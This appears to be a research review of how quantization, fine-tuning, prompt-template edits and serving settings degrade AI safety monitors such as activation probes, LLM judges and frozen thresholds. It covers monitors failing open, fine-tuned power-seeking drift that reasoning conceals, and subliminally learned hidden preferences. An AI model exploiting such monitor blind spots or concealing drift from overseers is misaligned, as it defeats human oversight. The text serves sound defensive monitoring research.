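Duan describes QLoRA as especially damaging. The table can't show whether the 4-bit base causes the damage, because the LoRA row averages over three kinds of training data and the QLoRA row covers only safety data.

The monitoring task mattered about as much as the update. The last column below, calculated from Duan's totals, gives ranges because the 16 large drops under quantization could belong to any of three monitors.

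| Monitor | AUROC before | Median change | Large drops, all updates | Large drops, fine-tuning only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal information in the text | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 50–54% |
| High-stakes situation (synthetic prompts) | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 31% |
| Unsafe request, from XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8–12% |

AUROC understates the loss for an operator who can tolerate only a few false alarms. The harmful-request monitor's median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests the monitor could catch at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

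Duan offers two reasons why the personal-information probes did worst. First, they detect specific details in otherwise matched text, and such fine-grained features may lie in directions that training displaces easily. Second, some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the model handles personal information. This can't be the main reason, because the probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each of the three updates that Duan examined most closely, including safety training. A third reason is that these probes started lower. By the formula above, a 35° rotation would lower a probe that started at 0.993 to 0.978, and one that started at 0.848 to 0.800.

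Duan trained a new probe on the updated model in each of 42 cells, and the median new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. This is the best evidence that the distinction survives. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found the same pattern in models still in training, where the movement was much larger. The probes' performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, but a linear map between the old and new activations, fitted without labels, restored it in all nine cases. Duan used a similar map to repair probes.

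Duan also trained a program to predict which probes would degrade, using only information available before testing the updated model. For a kind of update the program had not seen, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unseen model, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.67 and 0.64, which is unsurprising with only two models. Such predictions could help an operator decide which monitors to test first.

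### Why other tests found larger or smaller losses

Bakker and Louizos (2026) confirm the broad contrast with an independent test in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They trained probes on XSTest, froze them, and then either quantized two Qwen2.5 models or fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table gives the change in AUROC for ordinary linear probes, averaged over six layers.

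| Model | INT8 | NF4 | LoRA, 256 / 512 examples | QLoRA, 256 / 512 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.023 | −0.036 | −0.097 / −0.080 | −0.093 / −0.098 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.003 | −0.002 | −0.081 / −0.051 | −0.048 / −0.058 |

QLoRA was not consistently worse than LoRA here, which is another reason to doubt that the 4-bit base adds much damage. Quantization can harm a probe, as it did in the smaller model, although most of that loss came from a single layer. The anchored probes that Bakker and Louizos propose as a remedy lost less performance after fine-tuning.

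All three studies used XSTest, but Tsatsos found almost no loss, Duan a small one, and Bakker and Louizos a substantial one. How they chose and combined layers probably explains part of the difference. Tsatsos used the layer that best separated the groups. Duan reported the median across layers, which a few bad layers barely change, while Bakker and Louizos reported the average, which includes those layers. The training also differed. A probe at a well-chosen layer may therefore keep working after an update that ruins probes at other layers of the same network, but nobody has tested this by running all three methods on the same updates.

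On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that merely sound harmful, a weakness that AUROC on XSTest doesn't reveal. The probes may have kept working partly because they respond to alarming words, which stay the same when the model changes. However, Duan's personal-information probes also depend on concrete details in the text, yet they did worst. Tsatsos gave the models text without a prompt template, so his results don't cover the templated input that a deployed chat model receives.

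### A learned change that reasoning hides

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavioral tendencies, and the change may not appear in the answers of a model that reasons first. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase. Kaplan trained them on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share that had subtly harmful answers. He then asked 30 new questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task needed. Another language model classified the replies, and only replies that declined counted as aligned.

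The first three rows give the change in the percentage of aligned answers, relative to a version trained only on correct medical advice. The last row gives the shift in an activation direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the shift at 100% harmful data.

| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
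| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | Not tested | Not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen, activation shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

The version trained on 75% harmful data was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but the same weights gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often when it was off. Kaplan recorded the activations with reasoning off, and they had also moved most of the way.

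Kaplan tested how much reasoning it takes to hide the change by stopping the trace after a fixed number of tokens and making the model answer. At 75% harmful data, the drift was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning. At 100%, the same limit reduced the drift only from 39.8 to 20.4 points, and limits above 1,024 tokens gave no further reduction.

Reasoning made every version more aligned, which makes the result at 100% harmful data less striking. In the main experiments, the share of answers that were not aligned rose about 4.5-fold whether reasoning was off (from 12.2% to 55.2%) or on (from 3.4% to 15.5%). At 75% harmful data, the share rose 3.5-fold with reasoning off and at most slightly with it on, so the lower starting point can't explain that difference.

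Aligned answers don't appear to hide misaligned reasoning. Misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in under 2% of the replies Kaplan checked, though he had validated the classifier on answers and not on reasoning. He also replaced the reasoning trace with 256 tokens of meaningless filler. With 75% harmful data, the filler reduced the drift from 23 points to 15, while the model's own reasoning reduced it to 5. The filler's effect is uncertain because only one of four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically clear.

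Kaplan suggests either that the fine-tuning mainly changed direct answers, because its examples contained no reasoning, or that when the model reasons, its original safety training can again influence its answers. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test the first idea.

Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off because operators often shorten or disable it to save time and money. A model that passes its tests with reasoning on could behave differently after someone changes that setting. Testing with reasoning off is also useful for customers of a hosted model, who can't inspect its activations but may be able to turn reasoning off.

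Activations are hard to use as an alarm for harmful drift, even when an operator can inspect them, because harmless fine-tuning can shift them too. Training on correct advice moved Qwen's power-seeking measure about twice as far as the further shift that harmful answers added, yet it did not make the model's answers on these questions less aligned. Two training runs on the same data could also differ by about 20% of the full shift on some traits. Kaplan compares the harmful version with one trained on correct answers to the same questions, because almost any fine-tuning would look alarming when compared with the unmodified model.

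The correct-advice version still did worse than the unmodified Qwen in two ways. With reasoning off, its refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower, though Kaplan had not planned this comparison in advance. With reasoning on, it ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the test questions, which the unmodified model almost never did. An operator could count unfinished traces without a classifier, but couldn't use the count to tell harmful from harmless training, because the two versions ran out at similar rates.

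These results come from two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and, for most shares of harmful data, a single training run. Kaplan caused the drift deliberately and did not test ordinary provider updates. In the main experiments, he also discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, which may have hidden some drift. When he cut traces off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the 75% version drifted by 4.4 points. Nobody knows whether reasoning hides as much drift in larger models. Kaplan cites earlier work on Qwen3-32B that found misaligned answers with reasoning on, but that work used only training data that was entirely correct or entirely harmful.

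### When activations stay the same and answers change

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, found the opposite pattern after quantization. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a hidden preference for pandas through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from apparently unrelated data. They prompted one copy of the model to prefer pandas and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned other copies on those numbers and trained control models on numbers from a neutral copy.

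They then quantized all the models and asked each for its favourite animal. To measure the preference's strength, they subtracted the controls' average probability of answering "panda" from the trained model's, then divided the result by the same difference at 16 bits. The pairs of figures are for two training runs. HQQ and NF4 are quantization methods that need no sample text.

| Version | Panda probability, trained models | Panda probability, controls | Strength relative to 16 bits |
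| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits | 53.1% / 55.8% | 17.3% | 1 / 1 |
| 8-bit HQQ | 56.5% / 56.9% | 17.1% | 1.10 / 1.03 |
| 4-bit HQQ | 60.9% / 66.9% | 16.9% | 1.23 / 1.30 |
| 4-bit NF4 | 27.9% / 29.5% | 18.1% | 0.27 / 0.30 |

The total size of the rounding errors differed by only about 4% between the two 4-bit methods, so the arrangement of the errors must matter. Masud and Shefa checked this by shuffling HQQ's errors within each group of 64 weights, which kept the size of every error the same. Four random shuffles gave strengths between 0.22 and 1.58.

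Much less changed inside the model. Both methods preserved over 99% of the weight change from fine-tuning, measured along its original direction. At layer 14, the activation direction that fine-tuning had added kept at least 93% of its strength under both 4-bit HQQ and random noise of the same size. Yet HQQ made panda answers more common, while the noise lowered the panda probability by 1 to 22 percentage points. Masud and Shefa did not measure this direction under NF4, which changed behaviour the most.

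NF4 is also one of the formats that barely affected the safety probes on Qwen2.5-7B, so a probe that still works after quantization doesn't guarantee that the model will act on what it has learned as much as it did before. Masud and Shefa recommend testing the exact quantized weights that an operator will deploy.

Most learned behaviour may be less fragile than this preference. When Masud and Shefa instead trained models on text that openly mentioned pandas, to about the same initial strength, the preference stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 times its 16-bit value in the same three quantized versions. But that training took only 9 steps, compared with 342 for the number sequences, so they can't tell whether the first preference was fragile because it was learned from numbers or because training changed the weights more. They also tested only one harmless preference in one model, and measured it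 mainly from the first token of the answer.

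## What do changes to prompt templates and serving settings alter?

Editing a prompt template leaves the weights alone but changes the tokens that come before the model's reply. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $T(x)$ for the user's message $x$ wrapped in the template. The model gives each possible reply token $y_t$ the probability

$$p_\theta(y_t \mid T(x), y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

Quantization and fine-tuning change the model's weights $\theta$, and a template edit changes the template $T$. Either kind of change can alter the format of the reply, the length of the reasoning and the activations. Some serving settings, such as temperature, change how software picks a token from the model's output probabilities. Others, such as trimming old messages, change the model's input, much like a template edit.

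The position of an edit matters for an activation probe because later tokens can't affect earlier activations. A new sentence in the system prompt changes the activations over the whole user message, while a new sentence after the message changes none of them. Both edits change the input to a probe that reads the last token of the prompt.

### Format, voice and activations

Removing the chat template can change how models describe themselves. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight small instruct models about themselves, with and without their templates. With the template, 53% of replies contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI", and 1% claimed feelings or experiences. Without it, the figures were 36% and 15%. In three of the models, Maczan also found an activation direction associated with disclaimers. Adding this direction while the models ran without a template brought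 the disclaimers back. In Llama 3.1 8B, the disclaimer rate rose from 33% to 53%, compared with 52% with the template. These results come from only ten prompts, each repeated ten times per model, and few operators would deliberately remove a whole template.

Smaller edits can affect probes too. When Bakker and Louizos shortened the prompt around a set of trivia questions, probes trained on the same model lost more AUROC than anchored probes carried over from other models, which changed by only about one point. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations, so a much longer system prompt could plausibly make them less accurate too.

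### Length of reasoning

Some templates supply the first tokens of the reply, as Qwen-3's does when it inserts empty thinking tags. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single opening token matters in *Beyond the Opening*. They took GSM8K reasoning traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced only that token with "To", kept the next 199 tokens and let the model continue.

| Model (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | Remaining tokens, original opening | Remaining tokens, "To" | Accuracy |
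| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 88.6% → 86.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 483 | 94.8% → 93.7% |
| Llama-8B | 1,348 | 683 | 89.0% → 86.6% |

The first token keeps its influence because later tokens attend to it directly. Blocking that attention at the positions most sensitive to the first token shrank the gap in length between traces that began with "Okay" and traces that began with "First" by 51% to 96%. The experiment did not include templates. But the network computes the same thing whether the template or the model supplied the token, so a template that fixes the opening should have a similar effect.

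Text unrelated to the question can also shorten the reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on the same problems, presented alone, after an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation, and after a long passage of Shakespeare. The table gives average reasoning tokens for three of the models on GPQA-Diamond, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Problem alone | After an unrelated problem | After Shakespeare |
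| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 12,927 (89.6%) | 3,334 (88.7%) | 10,922 (89.6%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 12,364 (85.1%) | 4,722 (83.8%) | 6,939 (82.1%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10,762 (78.3%) | 4,476 (72.5%) | 3,711 (57.6%) |

Gemini's traces became 74% shorter while its accuracy fell by less than a point, so a test of final answers would not have revealed the change. The same test would have revealed it for gpt-oss-120b. Traces don't always get shorter after an unrelated problem, since Kimi K2 Thinking's became slightly longer on olympiad maths problems.

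The models seem to check their work less. Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces and had the model continue from that point, varying the text before the problem. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text and 46% of the time after 16,000 irrelevant tokens. Much less text may be enough to shorten a trace. A few hundred tokens could cut the average length of Qwen3.5-27B's traces on MATH-500 by 18%. Many system prompts are at least that long, though the study did not test whether they have this effect.

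Direct instructions about length often have less effect. According to *SEER* (2025), a system prompt that asked for concise reasoning shortened gpt-oss-20b's traces by more than half on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but the effect on most other models was small and inconsistent. Rodionov and colleagues instead asked gpt-oss-120b for maximum effort on the olympiad problems. Its traces grew by about 14% both with and without the Shakespeare passage, so the passage still halved their length.

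A template change may make little difference on one benchmark and a larger difference on another. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared two sets of markers around the reasoning of OpenThinker-7B and judged the results roughly equivalent. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 84.4% with one set and 83.8% with the other, but on LiveCodeBench it was 41.8% and 33.6%, a gap that seems too large to call equivalent. OpenThinker-7B was originally trained with the first set, so the second version may well have needed retraining. If so, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the template.

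Small changes to Japanese prompt templates halved accuracy on one task in 2023 work cited by *Coordinates of Capability* (2026). Instruction tuning seems to reduce this sensitivity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that almost all instruct models were less sensitive to the template than their base versions. The test used multiple-choice science questions and did not assess reasoning length or activations.

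### Settings that change without an edit

A server groups requests into batches, and the batch size usually depends on how many people are using the system. Different batch sizes make the processor add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using greedy decoding to rule out random sampling. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs. By the twentieth token, 25% of the paired runs were on different tokens, compared with none when the models used 32-bit numbers.

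Rounding itself had little effect on Khatri's probes, which classified spam and sentiment. Across changes of batch size and precision, only 0.076% of verdicts changed when the probes read the prompt. When they read generated tokens, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the two runs had produced different text, compared with at most 0.15% where the text matched. Verdicts flipped in both directions about equally often, so an operator should count the flips, as with changed answers after quantization, and compare them with those between two runs of the old release.

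### When a prompt edit breaks the output format

Other software often expects a model's replies in a fixed format, and a prompt edit can break that format. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, Zhu's paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, studies this problem. Zhu saved the replies to each version of a prompt and did not alter them afterward. Three judge models (language models that score other models' output) then rated the saved replies, each rating those from the two providers other than its own. Zhu built the summary tables from these ratings, so a reader can trace any figure back to the replies, and a new judge can score the same text.

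The task required replies in three sections. When the prompt stated this requirement, the judges marked the structure as missing in 8 of 48 ratings (17%). When the prompt only implied it, they marked the structure as missing in 34 of 48 (71%), and the mean total score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10. Failures increased on all five parts of the scoring rubric, which Zhu takes as evidence that the models followed instructions less well in general.

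That reading is less certain than the loss of structure. In one group of eight replies, the judge marked the structure as missing every time and gave an average total of 0.0, so it may have failed everything else once the sections were missing. The 48 ratings for each prompt also probably cover only 24 different replies, because two judges rated each provider's replies. The prompts did not get steadily worse as Zhu changed more of them, and some edited versions kept the format better than the original.

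### When the judge's own prompt changes

Zhu then scored that same group of eight replies, written by Gemini and judged by ChatGPT, with three versions of the judge's prompt.

| Judge prompt | Structure marked as missing | Mean total out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v0 | 8 of 8 | 0.0 |
| v1 | 0 of 8 | 8.0 |
| v2 | 0 of 8 | 10.0 |

An operator who changed judge prompts between two releases would have seen a total failure turn into a perfect score, even though the replies had not changed. This sensitivity to the judge prompt also weakens the main result. If v0 is the baseline judge, as the numbering suggests, these eight ratings are among the 34 failures, and using v1 for this group would reduce the failure rate from 71% to 54%. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* recommends fixing the judge's version and never pooling scores from different versions. A short program could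 check for something as simple as three required sections without a judge.

Eight replies is a small sample, but larger studies also find that judge prompts matter. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had language models review conference papers and counted how often each gave one of the two ratings that favor acceptance. The original instructions told the models neither to inflate nor to deflate their scores. Removing that sentence raised the accept share of four models by 8 to 21 percentage points. Replacing it with a statement that about 30% of papers are accepted raised Claude Opus 4.6's accept share from 82% to 92%, further from the stated rate, and left Opus 5.5's at 12%. In *MOSS* (2026), a framework for monitoring search and recommendation systems, changing the prompt or response format shifted the AUROC of a judge based on OpenAI's o3 by about 0.04 and made judges based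 on GPT-5 and Gemini materially worse.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the judge or the product has changed. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of items. The current judge then repeatedly rescores those items among the live traffic, and the monitor tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. A change in the product can't affect this gap, because the labelled items never change. If the gap sets off an alarm before the product's score does, or within 300 items afterwards, the monitor attributes the problem to the judge.

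Li tested this on two real changes. The rule gave the correct verdict in all 60 runs in which one Gemini judge replaced another, and in 110 of 120 runs in which the judge was given a stricter prompt. The usual method, which repeats a standard significance test on recent items each time a new one arrives, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. If the judge and the product change together, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge, so the operator still has to check the product after fixing the judge.

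### Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem

Between early March and 20 April 2026, Claude Code users complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. None of them altered the models' weights, and customers using the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

| In effect | Change | Kind | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
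| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Serving setting | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March to 10 April | Earlier thinking deleted on every turn after an idle hour | Serving setting, with a bug | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 to 20 April | Word limits on text between tool calls and on final replies | System prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. By Anthropic's account, its internal tests had found medium effort slightly less capable but much faster for most tasks, and the company misjudged how much users would mind the loss. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic's account contradicts InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, which states that internal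 evaluations failed to catch any of the three problems.

The second change was meant to save users money and time. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was meant to delete old thinking once, so that it had less text to process again. Because of a bug, it kept deleting thinking on every later turn, and Claude continued the task without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug removed text from the model's input, as a prompt edit could have done, although nobody had edited the prompt. It passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed thinking hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

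The third change was to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. During the later investigation, Anthropic ran ablations, removing one line of the prompt at a time and retesting with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line. Anthropic doesn't report the evaluation's size or margin of error. A small drop on one test among many could be chance, but the same drop in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations on each model before every change to the system prompt.

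The first two changes overlapped for twelve days and affected different users, so the reports looked like a general, inconsistent decline. According to InfoQ, an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 session files and found a clearer pattern, in which Claude had moved from researching before it edited towards editing first, with less reasoning. A lower effort setting could explain some of this, since it also reduces how many files Claude opens. The audit can't distinguish that effect from the effect of the deleted thinking, and Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims.

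### Separating the causes

When an update changes both the weights and the template, an operator can separate their effects by running each set of weights with each template and keeping everything else the same, including the test prompts, serving settings and judge. In this invented example, each figure is the share of 1,000 harmless prompts that a monitor flags at a fixed threshold.

| | Old template | New template |
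| --- | --- | --- |
| Old weights | 1% | 3% |
| New weights | 2% | 9% |

Comparing only the old release with the new one gives a rise of 8 points and no explanation. The other two cells show that the new template alone adds 2 points and the new weights alone add 1. If the effects simply added up, the new release would flag 4%. The remaining 5 points are an interaction, which is the difference between the template's effect on the new weights and its effect on the old ones:

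$$(9 - 2) - (3 - 1) = 5.$$

The new template adds 2 percentage points to the rate with the old weights and 7 with the new weights, so its share of the increase has no single value. Based on the table, the operator could keep the new weights and return to the old template, which would bring the rate down to 2%.

An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the noise of four cells. With 1,000 separate prompts per cell, the standard error in this example would be about 1.2 points, so an interaction of 5 points would be clear. With 100 per cell, the standard error would be about 3.7 points, and the same interaction could easily be due to chance. Using the same prompts in all four cells usually reduces the error.

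Testing the new weights with the old template may make no sense. If the new weights were never trained on that template's marks, poor results reflect the mismatch. In that case, the operator can swap only the ordinary text, such as the system prompt, and leave the marks alone. Maczan ran base models only on plain text, omitting the combination of base weights and template. The disclaimer rate was 12% for the base models, 36% for the instruct models without a template and 53% with one. Changing the weights first and then adding the template attributes 24 points to the weights and 17 to the template, but these three results don't show how the template would have affected the base models.

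Guo had two versions of Claude Opus review papers, each with Claude Code's own system prompt and with a one-line replacement. Each of the four cells covers 22 to 24 papers and gives the share that received a review on the accept side.

| | Claude Code system prompt | One-line system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 82% | 57% |
| Opus 5.5 | 12% | 12% |

The shorter prompt lowered Opus 4.6 by 25 points but changed none of the ratings by Opus 5.5. The newer model may be less sensitive to the system prompt, but it was also already at 12% and could not have fallen much. Anthropic's ablation of the word limits also compared two models and found the same 3% drop in both, so that evaluation gives no sign that the effect depends on the model.

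The same design works for a prompt and a serving setting. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), a search benchmark, letting the model think before answering raised accuracy from 37% to as much as 77% with the worst prompt layout, and from 89% to 96% with the best. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, because a layout that already scores 89% can gain at most 11 points. But an operator who tested the two layouts only with thinking on would see a gap of about 19 points, and turning thinking off to save money would widen it to 52.

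## Why can a threshold fail while the score still ranks cases correctly?

An update that moves all the scores together can keep the cases in the same order but leave the threshold in the wrong place, because the threshold was set for the old scores. In the largest failure that Shire and Kim measured, an update raised a frozen probe's false-positive rate from 1% to 15%, while its AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, fell by less than 0.006.

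### What AUROC leaves out

Suppose an update changes every score $s$ to $as + c$, where $a$ is positive. Adding $c$ shifts the scores and multiplying by $a$ stretches them, but neither changes which prompt in a pair scores higher, so AUROC stays exactly the same. If $S_-$ is the old score of a random harmless prompt, the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold $T$ becomes

$$P(aS_- + c \ge T) = P\!\left(S_- \ge \frac{T - c}{a}\right),$$

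so the old threshold now does what a threshold of $(T-c)/a$ would have done before the update.

For example, suppose scores for harmless cases follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while scores for harmful cases have a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation. An operator who wants a 1% false-positive rate sets the threshold at 2.326, because 1% of harmless cases score above it.

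| Change to every score | Equivalent threshold on the old scores | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.326 | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Add 0.5 | 1.826 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| Multiply by 1.2 | 1.938 | 2.6% | 86% | 0.983 |
| Multiply by 1.2, then add 0.5 | 1.522 | 6.4% | 93% | 0.983 |
| Subtract 0.5 | 2.826 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 |

In the last row, the monitor misses 43% of harmful prompts, up from 25%. It also raises fewer false alarms, so the change could easily be mistaken for an improvement.

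The same shift in scores multiplies the false-positive rate by more when the target rate is lower, because the tail of a bell curve shrinks proportionally faster further from the centre. Adding 0.5 standard deviations to every score multiplies the rate by 2.5 at a 5% target, by 3.4 at 1% and by 4.8 at 0.1%.

Real updates also reorder some prompts, but much of that reordering can have little effect on AUROC. The highest-scoring 1% of harmless prompts appear in only 1% of the pairs, so changing how they rank against harmful prompts can't move AUROC by more than 0.01. Even a shift in one whole group can have a small effect. If the harmless scores in the example rose by 0.5 and the harmful scores stayed the same, the false-positive rate would more than triple, but AUROC would fall only from 0.983 to 0.961. That drop is less than half the 0.05 that Duan counted as large.

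### Frozen thresholds on sixteen updates

Shire and Kim studied 16 updates between public versions of open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each old model, they trained five linear probes on different samples from 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They chose the layer where the probes ranked held-out prompts best and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the new model on the same test prompts and applied the old probes and thresholds to its activations. They repeated the test for two of the updates on a second dataset, giving 18 results in total.

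A 1% threshold set on 1,000 harmless prompts lies near the tenth-highest score, so a few unusual prompts can move it. To average out this noise, Shire and Kim split the harmless prompts 1,000 times into one part for setting the threshold and one for testing it.

Shire and Kim measure damage as the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it. A monitor "fails closed" if the ratio is at least 2, which means it flags far more harmless prompts than the operator intended. It "fails open" if the ratio is at most 0.5. They chose these cut-offs after seeing their first scores, so the failure counts below describe the results and don't test a prediction.

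The first phase covers six updates from a base model to its instruct version, and one from the Llama 3 base model to the Llama 3.1 base model. Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix are datasets of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Update (test data) | False-positive ratio, 1% target | False-positive ratio, 5% target | True-positive rate, 1% target | Change in AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to instruct (Aegis) | 17.4 | 5.2 | 39.6% → 79.1% | −0.0058 |
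| Mistral-7B v0.1 to instruct (WildGuardMix) | 9.5 | 3.5 | 71.3% → 89.4% | −0.0039 |
| Gemma-2-9B to instruct (Aegis) | 6.8 | 3.0 | 41.3% → 68.1% | +0.0014 |
| Llama-3-8B to instruct (Aegis) | 2.4 | 1.8 | 42.0% → 54.1% | +0.0048 |
| Llama-3-8B to instruct (WildGuardMix) | 2.1 | 1.6 | 69.6% → 79.8% | +0.0050 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to instruct (Aegis) | 2.2 | 1.8 | 41.1% → 53.5% | +0.0042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to instruct (Aegis) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 37.1% → 42.7% | +0.0040 |
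| OLMo-2-7B to instruct (Aegis) | 3.1 | 2.1 | 38.0% → 57.0% | +0.0043 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B (Aegis) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 42.0% → 57.0% | −0.0002 |

At the 1% target, eight of the nine cells failed closed, although three with ratios between 2.1 and 2.4 are borderline. In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 divisions.) On 100,000 harmless requests, that would mean about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

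The true-positive rate in that row also doubled, so an operator who counted only the harmful prompts caught would think the monitor had improved. If both groups' scores were normally distributed and kept their spreads, these rates imply that harmless scores rose by about 1.3 standard deviations and harmful scores by about 1.1. AUROC barely changed because the two shifts were similar.

The second phase covers four new releases of instruct models and five post-training steps, all tested on WildGuardMix. SFT is the supervised fine-tuning stage, and DPO is the preference-optimization stage.

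| Update | False-positive ratio, 1% target | False-positive ratio, 5% target | True-positive rate, 1% target | Change in AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 73.8% → 36.5% | −0.0043 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 77.3% → 83.9% | −0.0006 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 74.3% → 69.7% | −0.0040 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | −0.0010 |
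| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 3.7 | 71.0% → 89.8% | +0.0030 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | 1.1 | 1.0 | 82.9% → 83.7% | +0.0004 |
| OLMo-2-7B, DPO to final | 1.1 | 1.0 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.0000 |
| Tulu-3-8B, SFT to DPO | 0.8 | 0.6 | 82.5% → 77.8% | −0.0007 |
| Tulu-3-8B, DPO to final | 0.9 | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | −0.0001 |

Two cells failed closed and one, the Mistral update, failed open. After that update, the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before, and its false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value. By the same rough calculation, scores for both harmful and harmless prompts fell by about one standard deviation. The text given to the model didn't change, so the template can't be responsible. But the update also changed how the model encodes token positions and removed a limit on how far back its attention reaches, and Shire and Kim did not separate the effects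 of these changes from those of the new weights. A single case can't show how often updates make a threshold fail open.

Checking only false alarms can miss a drop in detection, as the Qwen row shows. Its false-positive rate at the 1% target barely changed after the update, but the share of harmful prompts the monitor caught fell by 4.6 percentage points.

Duan's AUROC criteria would have passed all 18 cells. They did little better on the first phase's results at individual layers, where they flagged two of roughly 100 damaged cases.

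A threshold can also keep working on ordinary harmless prompts but fail on a particular kind of harmless prompt. The Phi update multiplied the overall false-positive rate by only 1.2, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts, which merely sound harmful, 2.2 times as often. In the Mistral base-to-instruct update, the share of these prompts flagged at one middle layer rose from 5% to 48%.

### Why the two phases can't be compared directly

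Thresholds failed in eight of nine cells in the first phase and in three of nine in the second. Every update in the first phase started from a base model, while all but one in the second started from a model that had already been post-trained. The phases also differ in several other ways, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in failures.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
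| Text given to the model | The raw prompt | The prompt in each model's own chat template, except for the OLMo-2 base model |
| Tokens whose activations the probe averages | All of them | The user's message only |
| Test data | Mostly Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix |
| Harmless prompts that set the threshold | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Choice of updates | No written rule survives | By a rule fixed before any test scores existed |

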